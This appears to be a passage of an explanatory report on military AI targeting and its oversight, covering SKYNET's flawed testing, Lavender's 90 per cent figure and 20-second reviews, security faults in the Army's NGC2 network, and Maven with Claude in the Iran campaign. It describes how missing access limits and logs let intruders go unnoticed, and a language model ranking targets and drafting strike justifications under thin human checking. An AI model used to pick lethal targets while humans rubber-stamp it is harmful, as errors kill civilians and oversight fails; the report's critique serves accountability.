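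George Danezis, a privacy engineer at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that the result would improve if the NSA applied the program only to people already close to known suspects. The arithmetic supports him if the false-positive rate stays at 0.18 per cent. Suppose that 10,000 phones are in regular contact with suspects and 200 of them belong to couriers. The program would find 100 of the couriers and wrongly flag about 18 other phones, so 85 per cent of its flags would be correct. But couriers' friends and relatives travel the same roads and call the same people, so the false-positive rate among them would probably be much higher than among random Pakistanis. The NSA's analysts also wrote that they had scanned every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left the region, without first narrowing the list through known suspects' calls.

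The analysts also tried to limit false alarms by looking only at the top of the ranking. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, including six of the top 100. A random draw of 500 would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. This is some evidence that the program had learned something, but it doesn't show how many of the 500 phones belonged to couriers, because the NSA watches people for many reasons and can be wrong about them.

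The test may also have been circular. The analysts had trained the program on phones from intelligence reports, and such phones are likely to be under surveillance. If the analysts left those phones in the ranking, the program would have scored them highly because they were in its training data. The slides don't show whether the analysts removed them before counting. When the program was trained on only the seven couriers, the top 500 included five phones under surveillance, and the top 100 included one.

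### Testing too close to the training data

Patrick Ball, the director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of the test. He told Grothoff and Porup that if the NSA had trained and tested the program on the same records, its estimate of the program's accuracy was worthless.

A program tested on phones from its training data gets too high a test score, as does a launcher detector tested on frames from flights it trained on. Testers normally prevent this by holding some records back from training.

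The NSA hid each courier from the program before scoring it, so Ball's condition, as stated, doesn't hold for the couriers. The slides describe no such precaution for the 100,000 random phones. If the analysts trained the program on those phones and then counted false alarms among the same ones, it had already been trained to treat each one as innocent, and both false-positive rates are too low. The analysts may have kept a separate set for testing, or used a variant of the method that scores each phone only with trees that weren't trained on it, but two or three more lines on the slide would have been needed to settle this.

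Hiding one courier at a time is also a weak test because the seven, as Grothoff and Porup describe them, belong to a known cluster. If two couriers work for the same people and follow the same roads, a program trained on one will easily find the other. The test then measures how well the program completes a group the NSA already knows, but the NSA wanted the program to find unknown couriers. As Ball pointed out, the program will overlook people who differ statistically from the examples it learned from.

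Ball was milder in *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, an article in the trade publication SC Magazine. He called random forests a good method but said the training data were too few and unrepresentative and the checking was inadequate.

### From a high score to a strike

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was one the NSA thought probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received tapes from him for broadcast. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied.

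This result is ambiguous as a test of the statistics, although critics took it as proof that the program did not work. The program searched for people who move and call like couriers, and a journalist who meets al-Qaeda's leaders fits that pattern. The serious error was to treat that resemblance as membership, and the error may not have come from the program. The slide gives Zaidan's terrorist watch-list number, so The Intercept concluded that the government had probably suspected him before SKYNET scored him.

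Grothoff and Porup's headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of people. Near the end of the article, they acknowledged that they did not know what happened after a phone scored highly. By their figures, drone strikes in Pakistan had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004, so SKYNET could have caused thousands of wrongful deaths only if it had selected most of the dead.

The slides show no link between a score and a strike. The second set lists the courier program among many ways to analyse travel and phone use. A "human in the loop" then reviews the travel reports and decides which to pursue. An intelligence service also has a reason to leave a courier alive, because following him can lead to his superiors, as it led the CIA to bin Laden.

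But Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark makes it plausible that phone analysis contributed to strikes, but he did not mention SKYNET or say that a score alone was ever enough for a strike. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the program, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a public program.

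In *Zaidan v. Trump*, Zaidan argued that his place on the SKYNET list meant he was also on the U.S. government's list of people it might kill. In 2018, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim because he had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked or targeted. She was ruling on whether his complaint was plausible enough to proceed, and made no finding about how the government used the scores.

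Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who sued alongside him, got further with a claim based on five near misses in Syria, which had nothing to do with SKYNET. According to Ahl's *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist's Drone Lawsuit*, the government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would harm national security if disclosed, and the judge dismissed his case too. As in the A-12 litigation, secrecy kept the central facts out of court. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on other grounds in 2021.

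### Lavender's 90 per cent

Much less is known about how Lavender worked. The main source is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), which the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published in April 2024. Yuval Abraham based it on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to the officers, Lavender marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Early in the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a sample of its selections by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why it had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes, and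 that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks.

One officer said that he and his colleagues often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The check might catch a phone that a suspect had passed to his wife, but it would not catch a policeman, a cousin or a man with the same name as a fighter.

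If 10 per cent of 37,000 selections were wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The number of wrongful deaths may differ, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and attacks on homes also killed people the program had never marked.

Lavender's 10 per cent error rate can't be compared directly with SKYNET's 0.008 per cent, because Lavender's is the share of *flagged* people who were wrongly flagged, while SKYNET's is the share of *innocent* people who were. If Lavender scored all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, 3,700 mistakes would be a false-positive rate of about 0.16 per cent, very close to SKYNET's original 0.18 per cent. The same rate could make more than 99 per cent of flags wrong in Pakistan, but it would make a much smaller share wrong in Gaza, where suspected militants were a far larger part of a far smaller population.

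The precision of the estimate also depends on the sample size. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate could reasonably be anything from 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,100 people out of 37,000. The estimate also holds only for the cut-off score in use at the time. If commanders later lowered it to get more targets, they would have added people with weaker scores, and the 90 per cent accuracy figure would no longer apply.

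### The Israeli denial

The Israeli military disputes the central claims. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military as saying that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

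Parts of both accounts could be true. A program that cross-references sources can also rank people by how many sources point to them, and whether to call the result a prediction is partly a question of wording. An order to verify each target independently doesn't establish how long officers spent doing so in October 2023. But the accounts conflict on practice, because the officers described approving names in seconds without looking at the underlying intelligence, while the military says its rules require a real examination. Records of the approvals, with times and the files each officer opened, could largely settle this.

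Abraham's account relies on anonymous testimony from six officers, who may not have seen the whole process. But they described their own work, and some of what they said reflected badly on them. Their testimony that the checks were brief therefore seems credible for some units. The officers seem to have believed the 90 per cent figure, but outsiders cannot test it because they cannot examine the sample behind it.

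*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI about nine months into the war, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody could fully verify the reports unless the military opened its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that September that four digital tools the army used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It assessed the data and method from outside and did not measure Lavender's error rate.

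### What an outside statistician would have asked for

A statistician with access to either program would have started with the test data. For SKYNET, she could have had the analysts hide whole groups of associated couriers instead of one phone at a time, or train the program on one year's records and test it on the next. Either test would have shown whether it could find couriers unconnected to those it was trained on. She would have needed roughly 100 couriers who did not work together to estimate the miss rate to within about ten percentage points. The NSA had seven, all in one group, so she would probably have told the agency that the miss rate was unknown and that "50 per cent" was just a label for a cut-off.

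She could still have learned how many flags were correct by picking a few hundred flagged phones at random and having investigators look into each. According to the officers, the Israeli check worked this way, and it was the better choice for a program that produces a list of names. But if the checkers looked at the same intercepts that Lavender had used, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. A sounder design gives checkers different sources, hides the program's scores from them and mixes in people it did not flag, so that they can't assume every file belongs to a suspect.

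Checkers also have to agree on what counts as an error. A person may have a cousin in Hamas, work for a ministry that Hamas runs, or belong to its military wing, and the law of war treats these people differently. If checkers count any link to Hamas as a success, a program can be 90 per cent accurate even though the army may lawfully attack a much smaller share of the people on its list. The same question applies to accuracy figures for American targeting software such as the Maven Smart System. The definition also has to cover doubtful cases. If investigators confirm 60 of 100 names, clear 10 and reach no conclusion on 30, the share of correct names lies between 60 and 90 per cent, and reporting only the upper figure assumes that all 30 unresolved names are correct.

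Someone also has to measure the harm from errors, because an error rate gives every mistake equal weight. A false alarm that leads to a second look at some phone records does far less harm than one that leads to a bomb on a house. The statistician would want to know what happened to each flagged person: whether the service ignored, watched, arrested or attacked them, who else died in any attack, and what investigators later learned about the target. With those records, an army can compare the program's choices with those that analysts made without it, and can check whether producing lists faster leads it to kill more people by mistake.

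None of these requests would have required either service to publish anything. The NSA's slides list Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, as partners in SKYNET, so the agency could bring outside specialists into the work. Those partners helped build the system, but a few people who had the same access and had not helped build it could have asked how the analysts split the 100,000 phones.

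## The US Army's NGC2 network: what a code review found

The US Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that lets commanders follow a battle and give orders. It is much less secret than SKYNET or the A-12. The Army announces its NGC2 contracts, posts some requirements on a public website and has let reporters watch soldiers use the system. There is no public sign that it is a special access programme. But when an Army security official found serious faults in an early version in September 2025, the public learned of them only because journalists obtained the official's memo.

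The Army's older systems each handle one job, such as artillery, supplies or airspace, and exchange data poorly. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the four shared layers that are to replace these systems under NGC2. Radios and satellite links carry the data, and computers and cloud services store it. A common data layer organises it and makes it available to AI tools, and soldiers see the results in applications on tablets and screens. Many companies supply parts of NGC2, so a weakness in one company's product can expose data from all the others.

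### A prototype outside the normal purchasing rules

In July 2025 the Army chose a team led by Anduril, which makes drones and military software, to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The agreement was worth $99.6 million over 11 months (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Anduril's partners include Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company known for its intelligence work (Taylor, *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army*, 2025).

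The Army used an "other transaction", a looser kind of agreement that Congress allows for prototypes. The law permits one if a nontraditional contractor takes part, if all the main participants are small or nontraditional companies, if industry shares the cost, or if a senior official approves it because of exceptional circumstances. A company counts as nontraditional if, for at least a year, it has done no Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards, so it can do a good deal of other military work and still qualify. GAO found that the Army had relied on Anduril's own certification that it qualified. Lockheed Martin, one of the largest American arms makers, could receive a second agreement, for the 25th Infantry Division, because its team had a nontraditional member.

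A conventional contract includes many standard protections by default, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) points out that officials using an other transaction have to decide for themselves which protections to include. The Army's contracting director for NGC2 saw this freedom as an advantage and called the approach "completely non-traditional, unbureaucratic". Other transactions are no longer unusual, since the Secretary of Defense made them a default choice in March 2025 for software programmes that meet the legal conditions.

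### The memo of 5 September 2025

Seven weeks after the Army announced the award, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo on the prototype's security. Chiulli was the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, and also the official who could grant or refuse the prototype an authority to operate.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report, gives the main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need to know. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked for security. One of these had 25 high-severity flaws, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that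 the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

The memo also criticised how the Army was running the project. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

The two flaw counts should not be added together, because the 25 flaws had been rated as serious, while most of the others had not yet been assessed. Scanning tools raise false alarms, report the same weakness several times, and flag faults in parts of a library that an application never uses. If each of 600 findings takes half an hour to review, one person will need seven or eight weeks to sort them. Even if only 5 per cent prove serious, there will be 30 serious flaws. The Army has not published the actual share.

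As Reuters reported them, the findings concerned security and did not cover whether NGC2's AI tools give correct answers.

### How an enemy could use the faults

Without access limits, much of the classification system was ineffective. Under the rules, a supply clerk had no need to see intelligence files, but the software would open them for her and for anyone who stole her password or picked up her tablet.

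Without access limits, one device in enemy hands is enough to expose everything, so this risk grows with the number of devices on the network. An exercise in May 2026 used more than 2,500. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling into enemy hands, independently of the others, the enemy would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one.

Access control reduces the damage. Before opening a file, the software checks the user's identity, clearance and whether their job requires the file. A captured tablet might then expose one platoon's map but not the division's plans. This works only if people label the data correctly. Strict rules can also be dangerous in battle, because a gunner may need a target's position from a unit whose data he can't normally see.

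A log records who opened what and when. It doesn't stop an intruder, but without a log a disloyal soldier or foreign spy could copy files for months, and investigators would have to assume that everything had leaked. Monitoring software can search the log for odd behaviour, such as a clerk opening thousands of files at night. Intruders often try to erase evidence from it, so a well-designed network sends a copy to a separate computer that ordinary users can't alter.

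Some flaws in an application let an outsider run commands on the computer or pose as a legitimate user. Scanning tools, which look for known patterns, find many of these flaws but are much worse at finding mistakes in design. An application that shows secret data to everybody may still pass a scan on every line. A person has to check who has access, because the tool has no information about who should see what.

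The faults were more serious in combination. An intruder could enter through a weak application, reach all the data because nothing limited access, and leave no record. If the intruder could also change data, the AI tools might mislead a commander even while working as designed, because they would be using false positions or reports.

### The companies' and the Army's replies

Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported on the memo on 1 October 2025, nearly four weeks after Chiulli signed it. Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort vulnerabilities and reduce their risk.

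Palantir's reply is compatible with the memo, since the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications. But the reply doesn't settle who was responsible for the missing access limits and logs, which depend on how the parts of the whole system work together.

Garciga and Anduril reasonably argue that a prototype is for finding such faults early. The team was less than two months into an 11-month agreement, and faults are usually cheaper to fix before many units depend on the software. The review also worked better in one respect than the reporting on the A-12, where managers softened bad news or kept it from their superiors. Chiulli described the problems bluntly in writing, and the Army says it acted on them.

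But missing procedures are harder to excuse than unfinished code. The Army could have checked the outside applications before letting them onto the system, however early the prototype was. Soldiers were also using NGC2 for more than demonstrations. Anduril wrote on 30 September that they had used its software to fire 26 live howitzer missions at Fort Carson, Colorado. The argument that the faults were found early is strongest if the Army kept the prototype away from real secrets until it had fixed them, and the public record doesn't show whether it did.

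Palantir's shares fell by more than 7 per cent on the day Reuters published its report, although other news may have contributed. The internal memo had not caused a similar fall before it became public. A company that expects publicity to lower its share price has more reason to fix faults early, but also more reason to want reviews kept private.

### From prototype to full-scale contracts

The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the 2026 defence authorisation bill would withhold half of NGC2's development funds until the Army Secretary sent lawmakers a report on the network.

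The Army meanwhile tested the prototype in exercises held nearly every month. Its Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the office that buys NGC2, reported on one held in January and February 2026. According to GAO, the command found progress in all four layers but noted that the exercise had not tested the radio and satellite links to their limits. Five months after Chiulli's memo, the command still listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the tasks for later exercises, though other Army teams may already have done part of that work.

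In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year agreement worth up to $20 billion, which covers more than NGC2. In June it chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the common data layer, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Palantir stayed on as a partner, and Lockheed Martin's role became helping to install the layer Anduril had built.

In July about 10,000 people took part in a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin. The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" on 29 July, ending the prototype phase. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) quotes Dan Driscoll, then Army Secretary, as saying the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". His view matched wider policy, including a 2026 order to remove obstacles to fielding AI.

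On 30 September 2026 the Army awarded Anduril a further contract to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands Army units in the Pacific. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) puts the first payment period at $162.8 million. The $1.8 billion may overlap with the $20 billion agreement. Two weeks later the Army announced $93.6 million for nine companies to write more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*), which will add to the code to be reviewed.

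### The Army's account in August 2026

In early August, Army officials described a much stricter system to Axios in *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The table compares their account with the memo and lists the evidence an outside reviewer would need to check it.

| Fault in the memo | What officials said in August 2026 | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Any user could open all data | Soldiers log in once, and layered security controls work in the background | A test in which users try to open data above their clearance or outside their job |
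| The system kept no log of users' actions | Monitoring tools detect and isolate software that behaves oddly | Logs from an exercise, compared with what users actually did |
| Outside applications ran without Army security checks | Every application first undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review | The reports and approval dates for all of the 40 or more applications |
| Hundreds of flaws awaited assessment | Security teams scan software continuously | A count of how many flaws were real, how many remain and how long the repairs took |

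In a recent test, the monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour by one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had taken it over. This is encouraging, but monitoring applications is different from recording which files each soldier opens.

The single login shows why commanders and security staff may disagree. An earlier version made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. People tend to find ways around a requirement like that, so an easier login can improve security. But a single login also makes the controls behind it more important, because a thief who gets past it may not face another password.

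The Army also wants to change how it approves software. In April 2026 it was nearly ready to introduce a continuous authority to operate for applications, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Such an approval generally stays valid as long as regular checks find no unacceptable risk, so a company doesn't have to prepare new documents for each small change. This suits software that changes every week, but it depends on the checks covering the right things. If a scanner can't recognise a missing access rule, software with that flaw could keep its approval. The Army has also cut the number of officials who can authorise software. This may make the rules more consistently applied, but it leaves fewer people in a position to write a memo like Chiulli's.

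The faults are well established, since two news organisations saw the memo and neither the Army nor Anduril claimed it was false. The evidence for the repairs is weaker because it comes from the Army, which wants to expand NGC2, and Anduril, which sells it. Army Cyber Command did its own security assessments during the year of testing, and the exercise in May included simulated cyber attacks, but the Army has not published detailed results from either.

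Outsiders have confirmed other parts of the story. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* is based on a reporter's four days at Fort Irwin and conversations with dozens of soldiers. The soldiers found the location tracking and some of the AI applications useful, but said that equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications lacked data they needed. A visiting reporter can observe those things, but can't tell whether a tablet's access controls work by looking at it.

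GAO's auditors had far better access and spoke to Army officials, but they examined schedule and cost. They found that the Army had no detailed timetable for equipping 11 divisions and four corps by 2032 and no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost. Their published audit neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that the Army has fixed the faults described in the memo.

### What a contract has to grant

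Army engineers can inspect a company's source code only if the company gives them access to it. Companies usually deliver software in compiled form, which computers can run but people can barely read. Reviewers can scan a compiled program or attack it in a laboratory, but they will probably miss faults they would have found in the source code. A company worried about trade secrets may offer to let reviewers read the source code at its offices. The contract should then let them take their notes away with them, which the cost specialists on the A-12 could not freely do.

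Reviewers also need a component list, often called a software bill of materials, which names every third-party library in a program and the version used. If NGC2 had 40 applications with 150 libraries each, the Army could search all 6,000 entries within minutes of learning that one library had a dangerous flaw. Without the lists, it would have to ask each supplier and trust the answers, which would give attackers who read the same announcement more time to exploit the flaw.

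Data rights determine what the government may do with the code and data it receives. The right to run a program may not include the right to show its source code to an independent laboratory. Under federal purchasing rules, the government's rights depend partly on who paid for development. This makes the terms especially important for Lattice, the Anduril platform beneath NGC2. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) describes Lattice as proprietary, and the Army's award announcements do not specify the Army's rights to its code.

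GAO's April study found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model to assess disaster damage from aerial photographs but did not obtain certain data rights at the start. As a result, it could not share the results with other federal agencies or the states. Officials on the Maven programme still wanted more training on data rights and contract language after holding a two-day meeting about them.

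For a trained model, the contract should also cover the weights, the training records and the results of earlier tests. The government needs its own test data too. Federal guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to use data that the supplier can't see and that resembles real use as closely as possible. Hiding the data prevents the supplier from tuning its model to the test, even by accident.

Reviewing one version reveals little about the next, so the government needs the right to test updates. FEMA lacked this right for another AI tool, which helped communities plan for disasters. To meet a deadline, officials bought the tool through an existing contract, under which they could not require the supplier to test it after the award. The problem can be worse when an agency buys AI as a service, as in most of the contracts in GAO's sample, because the supplier may be able to change the model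 without delivering anything new.

Testing every update by hand may be impossible. If a full review takes three weeks and a company issues a new version every two weeks, each version will be out of date before its review ends. A contract can instead require automatic tests for every update and human review for major changes. The contract also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, since a delay could leave a known vulnerability unpatched.

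The right to test is of limited use if the contract doesn't say what counts as failure. Maven's early contracts had no clear AI requirements because the Pentagon wanted new tools as fast as possible, and officials found they could not hold suppliers accountable for their weekly deliveries. They later added performance standards for the models.

GAO examined 13 purchases that four agencies made through 44 contracts and other agreements. Four of the purchases were military, and NGC2 was not among them. The auditors chose varied cases instead of a random sample, so their study can't show how common these gaps are. They picked the military cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon doesn't have to, so outsiders can't easily draw a sample of their own.

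None of the four agencies required staff to record what they learned from buying AI, and officials told GAO that they had to work out how to buy it on their own. GAO recommended that the agencies start collecting these lessons, including contract clauses that had worked, and the Pentagon agreed.

Timing affects the price of these rights. The Army turned down one company's targeting software for a new combat vehicle because the licences would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million for the fleet. It could refuse because it did not yet depend on the software. NGC2's common data layer should make individual applications easier to replace, but the layer itself will become harder to replace as more applications rely on it. The Army therefore had the most bargaining power over access to the layer's code before June 2026, while Lockheed Martin was still offering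 an alternative.

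## The Maven Smart System: targeting software used in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System is the main software that American commanders use to find targets and plan strikes. It puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and written intelligence on one map. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, it helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. One was a school in the town of Minab, where more than 150 people died.

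The public learned about NGC2's faults from a leaked memo before the Army had used the network in a war. Maven has been used in the Iran campaign, but officials and the contractor have published almost nothing about its errors, though they talk readily about how fast it works and how much the armed forces use it.

### From drone video to strike planning

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the early image recognition and withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir then became the main industry partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to report that US forces already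 had Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017.

"Maven" can mean either a set of image-recognition models or the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays the models' results alongside much other information. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the government's satellite imagery and mapping, has overseen the models since 2022. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg put the platform wholly under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. CSIS estimates that the platform has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025, assuming that growth continued at the rate Palantir claims.

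The split between the imagery agency and the digital office complicates testing. The agency can show that a model recognises tanks, and the office can show that the platform displays the model's output. Neither result establishes whether a tired analyst will notice that the model has labelled a bus as a tank. Under the Pentagon's 2024 framework, that requires a separate test.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

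In 2024 the Maven Smart System at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Its image-recognition models search video and satellite images for objects such as vehicles, and the platform draws a yellow box around each one. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. The platform places the object on a map with intercepted signals, radar tracks and the positions of friendly forces.

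If the analyst treats the object as a target, the software lists the aircraft or missiles that could hit it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An authorized user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move each detection from one to the next by hand.

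Since late 2024 Palantir has also offered Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to the military on classified networks. A language model works with text, so it can summarise intelligence reports, answer an analyst's questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. A language model may leave out the one sentence in a report that casts doubt on a target, which is a different kind of error from an image model mistaking a tractor for a missile launcher.

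Some targets come from armies' lists of fixed sites, such as bases and bunkers, which analysts compile over years and load into the platform before a campaign. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites it had already identified. The image model may never examine a fixed site, so the accuracy of the strike depends on the record in the database.

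### What the accuracy figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to a Military Times summary, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The summary does not give separate rates for snow and desert, or a human score for the same adverse conditions. Without that human score, readers cannot tell whether Maven's accuracy fell more than the analysts' did.

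The figures also come without a definition of "correctly identified". If it means the share of tanks found, then in a set of images with 100 tanks, Maven would find 60 and an analyst 84. If the analyst searched all the images herself and then added Maven's finds, the two together would find about 94, provided their mistakes were independent. If she only checked the boxes Maven had drawn, she would confirm about 50, because she would never see the 40 tanks it missed and would fail to recognise some of the rest. Using Maven can therefore produce better or worse results than the analyst would get alone, depending on how she uses it. The real gain from working together would be smaller than this example suggests, because snow and camouflage hide tanks from analysts too, so the errors are not independent.

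Maven can still be valuable at 60 per cent, because analysts find none of the tanks in a video they have no time to watch. But the figures do not show how often Maven labelled a harmless vehicle as a tank, and that error matters more for civilians.

Engineers have presumably retrained the models since 2024, so these figures are probably out of date, but the Pentagon has not published newer ones. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but the best-known measurement it cites is of staff numbers. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the pace of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. This result does not show whether the smaller team made fewer mistakes.

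Manson's figures for daily capacity have the same limit. She told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. She also said the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

### A thousand targets in a day

The claim that AI chose 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war combines two numbers, one of which is a count of strikes. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported on 5 March that US forces had hit 1,000 targets in that time, and that Central Command had confirmed using AI to manage data.

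The count of strikes is well supported, but the number of those targets that the software proposed is not, and accounts of it differ even when they cite the same newspaper. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), citing The Washington Post's March reporting, write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets. Military Times, also citing the Post, wrote that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, which enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets.

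Many of the first day's targets were probably on lists drawn up before the war. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the pace of new targets slowed as US forces used up their original list, because analysts need time to identify and validate more targets. By then, according to Al-Monitor (2026), the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. On this reading, Maven's main contribution on 28 February was to sort known sites, match them to weapons and put them in order.

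The total for the whole campaign has a clearer origin. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of 8 April, which put the number of targets hit in the first 38 days at more than 13,000, or about 340 a day. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported that Stanley repeated the figure at a conference in May, saying that the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets. He did not say that Maven proposed them all. Breaking Defense called them 13,000 airstrikes, but one target may need several weapons, as with the school in Minab, which was hit by two missiles.

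Claude's role is even harder to isolate. US forces used it in the campaign even though the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic over the terms of its use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of Maven, measured in tokens, had risen by 4,425 per cent, to about 45 times its earlier level. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Use at one point reached about 20 billion tokens a day. This count would not distinguish summaries of weather reports from recommendations to bomb a building, and the Pentagon declined to give examples of what users had asked for.

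### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the first day of the war and killed at least 123 children. The building stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Central Command received the findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to delay the report until after the November congressional elections, although the Pentagon said the inquiry was still going on. The public knows about the findings mainly from unnamed officials with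 direct knowledge of the inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). These officials disclosed only part of the inquiry, and readers cannot check their summary against the evidence.

Outdated data is the best-established cause. The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a tool that was not linked to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entries and whose automated replacement is years late. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, and even an accurate image model would not have helped if nobody used it on a recent picture.

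Analysts and commanders also missed chances to correct the record. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Military doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this check on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone did it for Minab. Albergotti reported that reviewers would normally have checked the targets again in the last day or two, and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images if something seemed wrong.

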